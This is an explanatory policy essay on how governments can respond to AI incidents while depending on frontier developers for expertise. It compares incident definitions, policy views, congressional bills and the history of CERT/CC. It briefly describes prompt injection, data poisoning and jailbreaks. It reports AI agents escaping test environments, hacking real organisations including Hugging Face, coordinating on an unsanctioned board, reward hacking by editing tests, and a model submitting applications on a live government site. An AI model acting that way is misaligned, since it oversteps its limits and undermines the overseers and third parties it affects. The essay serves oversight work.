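# How governments can respond to AI incidents when the companies they regulate hold the expertise

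## What an AI incident is, and who has the means to respond

An AI incident is an event in which an attack on an AI system, its misuse or its malfunction causes or nearly causes harm. One example is a thief copying a company's unreleased model. Another is a chatbot feeding a user's delusions, even with no criminal involved. Governments have come to treat serious incidents roughly as they treat large cyberattacks or industrial accidents. They want to limit the damage, find the cause and prevent a repeat.

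A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge governments need to respond to an AI incident. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, knows how it trained its model, what the model did at a given time and how to switch it off. Officials may have to ask that company for help while also deciding whether to penalise it. Cybersecurity agencies have faced a similar problem since the late 1980s, because private firms write the software and run most of the networks that attackers target. Their experience is the closest precedent, though the comparison is limited because faulty models differ from faulty programs.

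### Two kinds of incident

The US government's working definitions come from a workshop that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held on 14 May 2026. NIST is the Commerce Department body that writes technical standards and guidance. It is not a regulator, and private companies may ignore most of what it publishes. It held the workshop as part of its work under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which asked for federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*.

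One category covers attacks on AI. Raunak and Cihon took its definition from a playbook by CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An event qualifies if, without lawful authority, it actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information they store. In plain terms, an intruder reads secret information, makes unauthorised changes, or knocks the system out. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker slips corrupt material into the data from which a model learns, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read as it works, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. Security specialists understand such attacks fairly well, and Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial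 Machine Learning*, a draft for NIST, classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

The other category covers harm from misuse or malfunction, where nobody has compromised the AI system's own security. It is defined more loosely, as an incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, though an agency may narrow this to harm to national security or public safety. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Their examples of malfunction include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as when a coding agent edits the test instead of fixing the program.

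Some incidents are hard to categorize. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack. They classify distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's output, as misuse when someone does it to get an uncensored version, although the owner might also see that as theft. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, another NIST talk that day, raised the case of a criminal who uses AI to write more convincing phishing emails. That falls outside the definition of an attack on AI, since the AI only makes an existing kind of crime more effective, and Nelson left open what new advice the victim's response team would need. In-Q-Tel (2026), the US intelligence community's nonprofit investment firm, instead sorts incidents by intent, separating backdoors and data poisoning from user error and data drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world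 changes).

These disputes over borderline cases matter less than a gap in the May definitions, which count an attack as soon as it threatens the system but count misuse or malfunction only after it has done harm. Events that summer made this look too narrow. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

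In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices, added another term, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. A control incident occurs when an agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as produce text, takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. This applies even if the actions affect nobody outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

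This definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker induced, so misbehavior caused by a prompt injection still counts as an attack. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a system or its information, and a control incident by its source, which is an AI system. One event can be both, since an agent acting on its own may break into somebody else's network. A control incident need not affect anything outside the company running the agent, so that company may be the only party that ever learns of it.

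### Sharing, reporting and responding

Information about incidents moves in several ways, and policy debates often run them together. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, pulled them apart at the May workshop. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) draws the distinction by purpose, timing and direction:

| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
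|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Back and forth among developers, researchers, government and civil society |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from a company to a public authority |
| Incident response | Containing the harm and repairing it | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Back and forth among internal teams and the parties affected |

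A developer shares information when it tells its rivals about a new trick for getting past safety filters. It reports an incident when it notifies an authority, by a legal deadline, that someone has used the trick to do damage. Neither sharing nor reporting stops an agent that is still running. In cybersecurity, much of the sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where firms from one sector, such as banking, exchange data about threats.

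FMF warned governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, setting deadlines too short for a proper analysis, and assuming that a duty to report can replace an ability to respond. The first two warnings suit FMF's members, who would have to meet those duties and deadlines, and FMF itself takes no part in mandatory reporting. The third is sound regardless of who gives it, because an agency could collect many well-written reports and still employ nobody able to stop a faulty AI agent.

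### The bodies involved

In the United States, a serious incident would involve several public bodies. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the private operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. NIST houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models with their developers. Documents since October 2026 call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The National Security Agency describes its mission as gathering foreign intelligence from electronic signals and providing cybersecurity (NSA 2026). It now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which wrote the October guidance with NIST and CISA.

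The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is somewhat separate from government. It has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988 from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) describes as a federally funded research and development centre.

CERT/CC handles vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit to cause harm. The term covers more in AI than in ordinary software. FMF counts jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak may be just a cleverly worded request that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Outsiders who find a vulnerability usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. They may still be sued for having probed the system. Researchers therefore ask for a safe harbor, a rule or promise that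 nobody will sue, prosecute or penalise a person who meets stated conditions.

### A hypothetical failure at five banks

Suppose a software vendor sells banks an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent compares the ledger with payment records and corrects mismatches. It runs on a frontier developer's model, which the vendor accesses over the internet and thousands of other businesses also use. One night the agent rewrites settled entries at five banks. By morning customers see wrong balances, and payments that depend on those balances begin to fail.

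The responders will want logs first, and no single party has them all. Each bank has a record of which entries changed, when, and under whose credentials. The vendor has the instructions it gave the agent and a history of the tools the agent used. The developer has the model's inputs and outputs, perhaps with its intermediate reasoning, unless the developer's contract required it to delete them. Only the developer can search its other customers' traffic to see whether the same thing has begun elsewhere, for example at an insurer.

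They may also need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, for instance to look for a backdoor that someone planted during training. The developer of a closed model controls the weights and guards them as its most valuable property. If the vendor had built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an outside laboratory could start work immediately, but nobody could recall the model.

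To reproduce the fault, investigators need the weights of the right model version, the vendor's software around the model, and the banks' data as it stood that night. Agents are nondeterministic, as NIST, NSA and CISA point out, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. Investigators would therefore have to run the scenario many times, which takes a lot of computing power and people who know the model well. The developer has both but lacks the banks' data, and confidentiality rules may stop the banks from simply handing it over.

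Companies at every level can stop the agent, but their actions affect very different numbers of users. A bank can cancel the agent's credentials, which protects only that bank. The vendor can switch off its product for all five banks. The developer can cut off the vendor, return to an earlier version of the model, or withdraw the model from everyone, including a hospital that has had no trouble with it and has built its appointment system on it. A government may have the legal authority to order such a withdrawal, but the developer's engineers would have to carry it out.

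The developer knows almost nothing about the banks' own systems. Bank staff or their software suppliers know which ledger to trust, when the last clean backup was made and which payments must go out before noon, and banking supervisors know some of this too. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, advises owners of AI systems to prepare in advance by listing every account and key the system uses, tracing its data from end to end, writing down the ways it fails, and deciding what they can isolate without halting the business. A bank that has done this can cut the agent off without waiting for anyone else or having to ask the vendor what the agent could reach.

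So the developer does not hold everything needed to respond, and government has some information and abilities that no company has. The NSA might know that a foreign intelligence service had been probing the same banks, and CISA can warn the sixth bank. How the parties should divide the work is not settled, even on paper. More than 400 people met to discuss the open questions at a NIST workshop in May, but NIST's November notice of the workshop report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

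### Judging a company on its own evidence

The developer's evidence matters most in establishing the cause. A payment reference may have contained a hidden instruction that the agent followed, which would make the incident an attack and the developer and the vendor partly its victims. The agent may instead have learned in training that a reconciliation is finished when the mismatches disappear, and altered the ledger to remove them. That would be a malfunction, and would raise questions about how the developer trained and tested its model. Or the banks may have let the agent change entries that it should only have been able to read. These explanations look much alike to the banks. The developer holds most of the records that would distinguish them, and it has a large stake in the answer.

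This is the dependence problem, in which a government must rely on the company whose conduct it may have to judge. It arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated on a message board that nobody had sanctioned. The outside account of what happened, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days on site at OpenAI and studied the behaviour of roughly 700 agents that the company had meant to keep apart. The team was small and the visit short for so much material, and nobody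 could have done the same work without OpenAI's cooperation or a legal order. Critics whom Johnson cites ask why OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few little-known nonprofits for such work when established incident response firms exist.

A developer can also hold the evidence without having understood it, so it may not yet know what its agents did when a government asks. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read.

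Even before that summer, expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while government was "playing catch-up", according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage the risks alone. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* also proposed that an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI include representatives of the AI industry.

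This kind of reliance can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribery can cause capture, but here it is more likely to happen gradually. Officials who learn everything they know about a model from its developer tend to adopt the developer's view of which risks are serious and which remedies are reasonable. Officials who hope for another briefing or a future job also have a reason not to press the developer. In the bank case, a captured agency would accept the developer's finding that the banks had set the permissions wrongly, without asking to see how the developer had tested the model.

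Keeping the company at a distance also has a drawback, because a firm that expects punishment for what it reveals will reveal less. The log that could help five banks restore their ledgers by evening is also evidence in the lawsuit that follows, so the firm's lawyers may advise sending a summary next week instead. Near-misses are the easiest thing to keep quiet about, since nobody outside the firm knows to ask. CNAS expected the voluntary arrangements between AI companies and the federal government to prove insufficient over time because companies have more to lose from openness as the stakes rise.

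Measures that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. Subpoenas and fines keep an agency from getting too close to the industry, but they also lead companies to disclose less. Promises of confidentiality encourage engineers to talk, but officials then find it awkward to take action against them. Nor can a government deal with cooperative firms and suspect firms separately, because the same firm can be both. In the bank case, the firm's engineers are helping to restore the ledgers on Monday, and by Friday a regulator may have begun investigating it.

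## Four views of what government should do

People who work on this problem hold four main views. Some want to protect companies that talk to government, to encourage them to share more. Others would require companies to report and would give officials the power to act on what they learn. Some internet policy scholars and security researchers would leave most of the work to developers, software maintainers and independent testers, and give government a limited role. And some think government should start by hiring people who can understand what the companies tell it.

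A small incident from 2026 shows how these answers differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on the State Department's live site, submitting 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the War Department, in charge of designing a process for that. A day later NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary incident practices.

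Supporters of voluntary sharing will point out that Anthropic came forward. Supporters of legal duties will reply that officials hear only from companies that choose to come forward. People worried about public expertise would ask who in the State Department could have checked Anthropic's account.

### Protect the firms that share

Suppose a developer notices that a group of accounts is stealing its model's abilities, and that rival developers could block the same group that day if they knew. The developer's lawyers can think of several reasons to wait. A customer might sue over privacy. A competition authority might ask why rivals were exchanging information. A regulator might read the warning as an admission of weak security, and a journalist might obtain it through a public records request. The firm that shares the warning takes all these risks, while other firms get most of the benefit.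 So it may keep quiet, even though every firm would be safer if they all shared such warnings.

In cybersecurity, Congress tried to remove those reasons with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Sharing under the Act is voluntary. A firm that shares threat data in the way the Act sets out is protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The sharing is also exempt from antitrust law, and the data is exempt from public records requests. Regulators may not use the data to take enforcement action over the firm's lawful activities. The lawsuit protection does not extend to what the data reveals, so a customer who lost money in an attack can still sue over the loss.

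The Act lapsed in 2025, and Congress then extended it only to the end of September 2026. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, welcomed the extension but complained that short renewals repeatedly leave companies and agencies uncertain. ITIF wants Congress to renew the Act for several years, keep the liability protection, and ensure that a government shutdown cannot interrupt it. It also wants the law to support sharing information about incidents and best practices as well as threats. Trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, have lobbied for renewal, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called for it in 2025.

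Some of the Act's supporters already see it as part of the answer to AI. In mid-2026 Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told a congressional panel that Congress should renew the Act as a baseline for companies and government to respond together to AI-enabled attacks. This account comes from a critic, the Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group.

Under this approach, the developer in the earlier example could send its logs to the five banks and to CISA that same evening, without its lawyers worrying that doing so had created a new liability. The 2015 Act would probably need new wording, because Congress wrote it for threats to computer systems, and an agent that falsifies a ledger with no attacker involved is a fault rather than a threat. Supporters expect the cybersecurity record to show that firms shared more once they had protection and share less whenever it lapses.

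### Oblige firms to report, and let officials act

Legal protection removes some reasons for silence, but a firm may also keep quiet to protect its reputation, its share price or the launch date of its next model. Supporters of legal duties think these other reasons are stronger. In September 2026 a coalition that included Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed and published, they complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories called the companies' voluntary promises a step forward, but said they go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

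In March 2025, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) set out a detailed three-phase plan for handling incidents that involve the most extreme threats, such as an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, an engineered pathogen, or an autonomous system that escapes control. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. The plan borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, but hardly at all from cybersecurity. Ortega chose the first three fields because their worst accidents could kill thousands of people quickly, and argued that AI's worst accidents soon could too.

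In the preparatory phase, before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. Its main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, for example that the model cannot help a technically able person with no security training to find and exploit flaws under realistic conditions. Test results support the narrower claims, perhaps from a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it.

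An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert to intercept and alter the traffic of critical infrastructure, and later finds somebody using the model to learn how to do this at an electricity substation. The developer has to report it, even if the power supply was never interrupted. Ortega prefers this test to one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of several harms. If none of the developer's staff on duty knows water systems, they may be unable to tell what a flood of junk traffic aimed at a treatment plant could plausibly lead to. Comparing the event with claims they wrote months earlier should be quicker. Near-misses count too, as they do in nuclear power. In 2024 the operator of an American nuclear plant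 had to report that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown.

This definition lets a developer report less by claiming less. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims that any serious attack would undermine. But Ortega doesn't say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and a developer's lawyers would dispute that threshold.

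In the rapid response phase, the developer must notify the agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. It could phone a line that is open day and night, or fill in a short form describing the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the company's response so far. The 24-hour limit is a compromise between the developer's need to consult experts and the agency's need to move quickly. The National Institutes of Health already gives laboratories 24 hours to report that an organism has escaped containment, and nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. The agency then coordinates any necessary containment, for instance by bringing grid companies and other agencies together to restore power.

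In the last phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", the danger has passed and the agency may investigate. It could demand documents, logs and access to the model. Much of that access would be "black-box", which means sending the model inputs and studying its outputs, with some access to its internal workings to speed up the investigation. The agency could then require every relevant developer to strengthen its safeguards, including developers that had no part in the incident. Ortega cites the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing at least two inspectors at every plant. Ortega would give a single agency the power both to investigate and to make rules. Aviation splits these powers between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, and the Federal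 Aviation Administration, which makes them.

Ortega's worked example is an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer had claimed in its national security case that the model's guardrails could withstand jailbreaks, so the discovery weakens that claim. Six hours later the developer phones the agency, having already blocked the attacker's access. The agency warns the grid and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement. Twenty days after the report, the agency asks for the complete logs and finds a new jailbreak that got past the filter meant to stop such requests. Its analysts work out which parts of the attacker's text made the jailbreak work and turn the result into a test that all developers must run before releasing a model.

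Two gaps in Ortega's plan matter more now than they did in 2025. First, the plan covers only publicly available models, though Ortega says national security cases could in principle extend to models a company uses internally. As written, it would miss a model that breaks out of a test environment before release, as happened in the summer of 2026. Second, Ortega declines to consider whether an agency would have the technical skill to investigate, and nearly everything the agency does from day 20 onward in the worked example depends on that skill.

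Cybersecurity offers a useful test of the idea, though Ortega does not rely on it, because several governments have moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting of cyberattacks. Supporters of legal duties would expect the record to show that officials learned of attacks they would otherwise have missed, and early enough to help.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three share a basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The bills differ a good deal in what the government would know and could do on the day of an incident.

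Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan issued a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Under the July version, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that developers would have to report within 72 hours, and that three of the four events that trigger a report involve no harm. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls (unless a test was designed to provoke this), and loss of control of a model. The post's author, who is not a lawyer, thinks that any escape from a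 test environment would count.

The July bill gave the government much less power to intervene than to obtain information. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it because the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If an agent corrupted the ledgers of five banks, the incident might therefore lead to a report within three days, but an emergency order would be unlikely unless the losses grew enormous.

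The FRONTIER Act would rely mostly on expertise outside government. The government would license private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer was following it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports that the November revision added AI that improves itself as a category of catastrophic risk. The Act still sets no binding federal safety standards.

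Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and create a licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing here too. If an approved model later failed, officials would presumably already have test results to compare with the developer's account. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, likewise describes the administration's supposedly voluntary model reviews as a de facto licensing regime. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

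The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs justified it by saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The bill would require incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers use them internally, as well as before release. Of the three bills, this one does the most to reduce the government's dependence on what developers tell it, because officials would already have worked with a model by the time it failed. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against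 third parties, so a company hacked by an escaped model could sue the developer.

However, the draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among the measures that wait, the Secretary could halt a model during that time but would have nobody inside the company to advise on whether to do so.

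### Leave disclosure to the people who can fix the flaw

The Internet Governance Project regards much of this as a mistake. Its immediate objection is to a federal clearinghouse, proposed in the June executive order, that would coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and help distribute patches to government and critical infrastructure. The order responded to a real change, since advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find a flaw and write the code to exploit it almost at once. Most speakers on the congressional panel thought some institution had to help organisations that face dozens of new vulnerabilities a day.

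The Project doubts that a federal body would help. The government's automated exchange of threat data under the 2015 Act lost most of its participants after 2020, and the Project thinks firms stayed away because the data lacked the context they needed to act on it, with fear of the law playing little part. "The legal roadblocks are a myth," it writes, noting that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long held that properly designed sharing of technical security data does not violate antitrust law. If that is right, renewing the Act would do little good, and the Project opposes renewal.

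The Project objects even more strongly to the order's review of new models. The order encourages firms to hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, while officials help choose which "trusted partners" may have it early. The Project thinks this delays tools that defenders need as much as attackers do, reveals more of each company's algorithms and weights to the state, and creates an opening for regulatory capture. Those who want stronger regulators also worry about capture, but the Project concludes that officials should not decide who gets a model first, because that power makes them worth capturing.

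The Project instead wants coordinated disclosure without a central clearinghouse. Its main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos directly to private security partners and system defenders. They used it on their own code, found thousands of flaws, and patched them before attackers could exploit them. A network operator has its own money and its customers' data at stake, and it knows which other systems a patch might break. A clearinghouse in Washington lacks that knowledge. The Project concedes that Glasswing was run as something of a club and that its governance needs to change. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast made the same point on the panel and mentioned a recent paper with criteria for granting early access responsibly.

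This argument is about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. If it were applied to incidents in AI systems, whoever found a jailbreak would warn the developer, who would fix it and alert other developers before anyone published it. The five banks, the software vendor and the developer would work together to fix the faulty agent, and CISA would perhaps pass the warning to other banks. Supporters can cite decades of coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity, much of it not required by law.

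Researchers who test AI systems from outside want a legal safe harbor for research done in good faith. They too think that flaws come to light when many people look for them. A company's own testers work to its deadlines and have some idea of what it hopes they will find, while outsiders try things that nobody inside considered. Yet terms of service often forbid the testing that exposes flaws, and a tester may lose an account or face a claim under anti-hacking law for typing a request that shows a safeguard does not work. When researchers give up for fear of this, neither the company nor the government knows what it has missed. Many software companies once threatened people who reported flaws and now pay them, and these researchers expect AI companies to make the same change.

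### Build public expertise first

Even if the developer in the bank case withheld nothing and gave the government every log and full access to the model by midnight, an agency with nobody able to interpret that evidence would still depend on the developer to explain it.

In a November 2025 report, CNAS argues that the federal government should be able to understand what advanced AI can do, change policy quickly when the risks change, and contain incidents. To improve its understanding, the government would make CAISI its centre of technical expertise on AI, put it in charge of coordinating AI risks across agencies, and fund it properly. To change policy faster, it would set up a working group on AI and national security under the White House's science office and the National Security Council. Officials would also write contingency plans for particular scenarios so that they could act quickly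 if one occurred.

CNAS's recommendations on incident response build on existing cybersecurity practice. AI companies and experts would help update CISA's response playbooks, which set out who does what in an emergency. Government, companies and nonprofits would regularly hold joint tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. After a real incident, a formal review would identify lessons. CNAS also wants the United States to discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

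CNAS would support compulsion if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. It wants the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case that happens, and it asks Congress to protect whistleblowers in AI companies. It also argues, for people who dislike regulation, that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back by decades, and that a government that handles an AI incident competently could prevent a similar panic.

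Later writers have applied the same concern to particular laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques OpenAI's published blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist, and someone has to invent a test before a company can pass it. The Institute concludes that the obligations, though they look like a list, are a sequence in which some steps must come before others.

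*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar criticism of that bill. The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one that only the developer's own staff used. That is a large power to give an office that, according to the post's title, the bill barely creates.

Those who put expertise first would expect the cybersecurity record to show that an agency benefits from private help to about the extent that its own staff can understand and check it. They would also expect exercises to help, since people who have rehearsed together already know whom to call.

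### Which views fit together

Most actual proposals combine these views. In June 2026, a month before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included money for public expertise, duties for firms that might not share information, and protection for firms that do. It would have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and put it in charge of licensing private verifiers, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. The draft would also have required audits of the largest developers every six months, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and extended the 2015 Act to 2035, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026).

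CNAS combines the same elements over time, starting with voluntary sharing and keeping a plan for compulsion in reserve. The FRONTIER Act pairs legal duties with expertise from licensed private firms. The Foundation for American Innovation welcomes this approach because those firms have more capacity than government and have to compete with one another. The White House has been moving in the same direction without waiting for Congress, and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Any of these arrangements could include protection for outside testers.

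It is harder to combine protected sharing with strong powers to investigate. A developer will not put much trust in a promise that regulators cannot use its log if the same agency can demand that log later. Lawmakers could create a protected channel for warnings and a compulsory one for serious incidents, but firms would have to believe that no information passed between them. Ortega's single agency, which could both investigate and impose changes, would not have this separation.

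The Internet Governance Project's position is also hard to combine with the others, because the Project opposes the clearinghouse, the renewal of the 2015 Act and federal review of models before release. Making the review voluntary would not resolve its objection. The June order already calls the review voluntary, but the Project thinks the incentives to take part are so strong that it is barely voluntary in practice.

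The sides also don't divide simply into industry and government. When the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models, the company complied and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Each of the three bills would create roughly that kind of power.

### Five questions of fact

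People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as how much delay in releasing a useful model is worth accepting for safety. They also disagree about how companies and agencies behave, and cybersecurity provides evidence on five points.

1. Do companies tell an agency more when it has no power to punish them? Supporters of protected sharing think so, and would keep the officials who help apart from the officials who enforce. Ortega would give one agency both jobs, which works only if companies go on cooperating with investigators who can also impose costly changes on them.
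2. Does legal protection lead firms to share more, and is what they share any use? ITIF thinks the 2015 Act is essential to cooperation. The Internet Governance Project thinks it has failed, and that the law was never the real obstacle.
3. Do compulsory reports reach government early enough, and with enough detail, for anyone to act on them? Ortega's 24 hours and the July bill's 72 both assume that a developer can find out something useful in that time. FMF, the developers' association, has warned that short deadlines get in the way of proper analysis.
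4. Do safe harbors bring out flaws that companies would have missed or hidden? Outside testers say they would find more if they did not fear being sued, and CNAS expects something similar of employees who could speak without risking their careers.
5. Can government run an emergency response with borrowed experts? If contractors, licensed verifiers and engineers on loan from the companies are enough, government can manage with a small staff of its own. If they are not, CNAS is right that expertise has to come first, and a law that grants emergency powers before anyone has hired the staff to use them has things in the wrong order.

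## Does trust depend on keeping help apart from enforcement?

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between machines on the early internet. It got in through flaws in common network software and by guessing weak passwords, and it reinfected machines so often that thousands became unusable. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and had fixes within days. Distributing the fixes was harder, because many sites had been disconnected from the network for safety and the people who ran them had no agreed way to reach one another.

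An official at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had paid for much of the network, expected more attacks and proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. They named it the Computer Emergency Response Team instead. In December, DARPA (1988) announced that the team would serve researchers on the internet and be a prototype for similar teams elsewhere.

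At first, trust depended largely on people knowing each other. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) traces the team to the informal network of experts who had beaten the worm, and *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes an early system of coordination that rested on interpersonal trust. By the mid-1990s the internet had grown too large for this, and incident responders began to build professional standards and institutions so that people who had never met could work together.

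The team, which became CERT/CC, was useful to both researchers and vendors. In those years, a researcher who found a flaw could report it to the vendor, which might ignore it, or publish it, which would also alert attackers. CERT/CC knew whom to contact, could keep the researcher anonymous, and was harder to ignore than a stranger's email. Vendors got a private warning and, when a flaw affected several companies' products, a go-between that all the competitors would talk to. In 2008, after Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, CERT/CC helped many vendors release their patches on the same day.

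CERT/CC's neutrality had satisfied vendors, but researchers also wanted a deadline for publication. Through the 1990s, CERT/CC generally kept a report private until the vendor had a fix, and some vendors were slow to produce one. Impatient researchers posted their findings to Bugtraq, a public mailing list that started in 1993. In October 2000, CERT/CC changed its policy and began publishing reports after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

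### From report to publication

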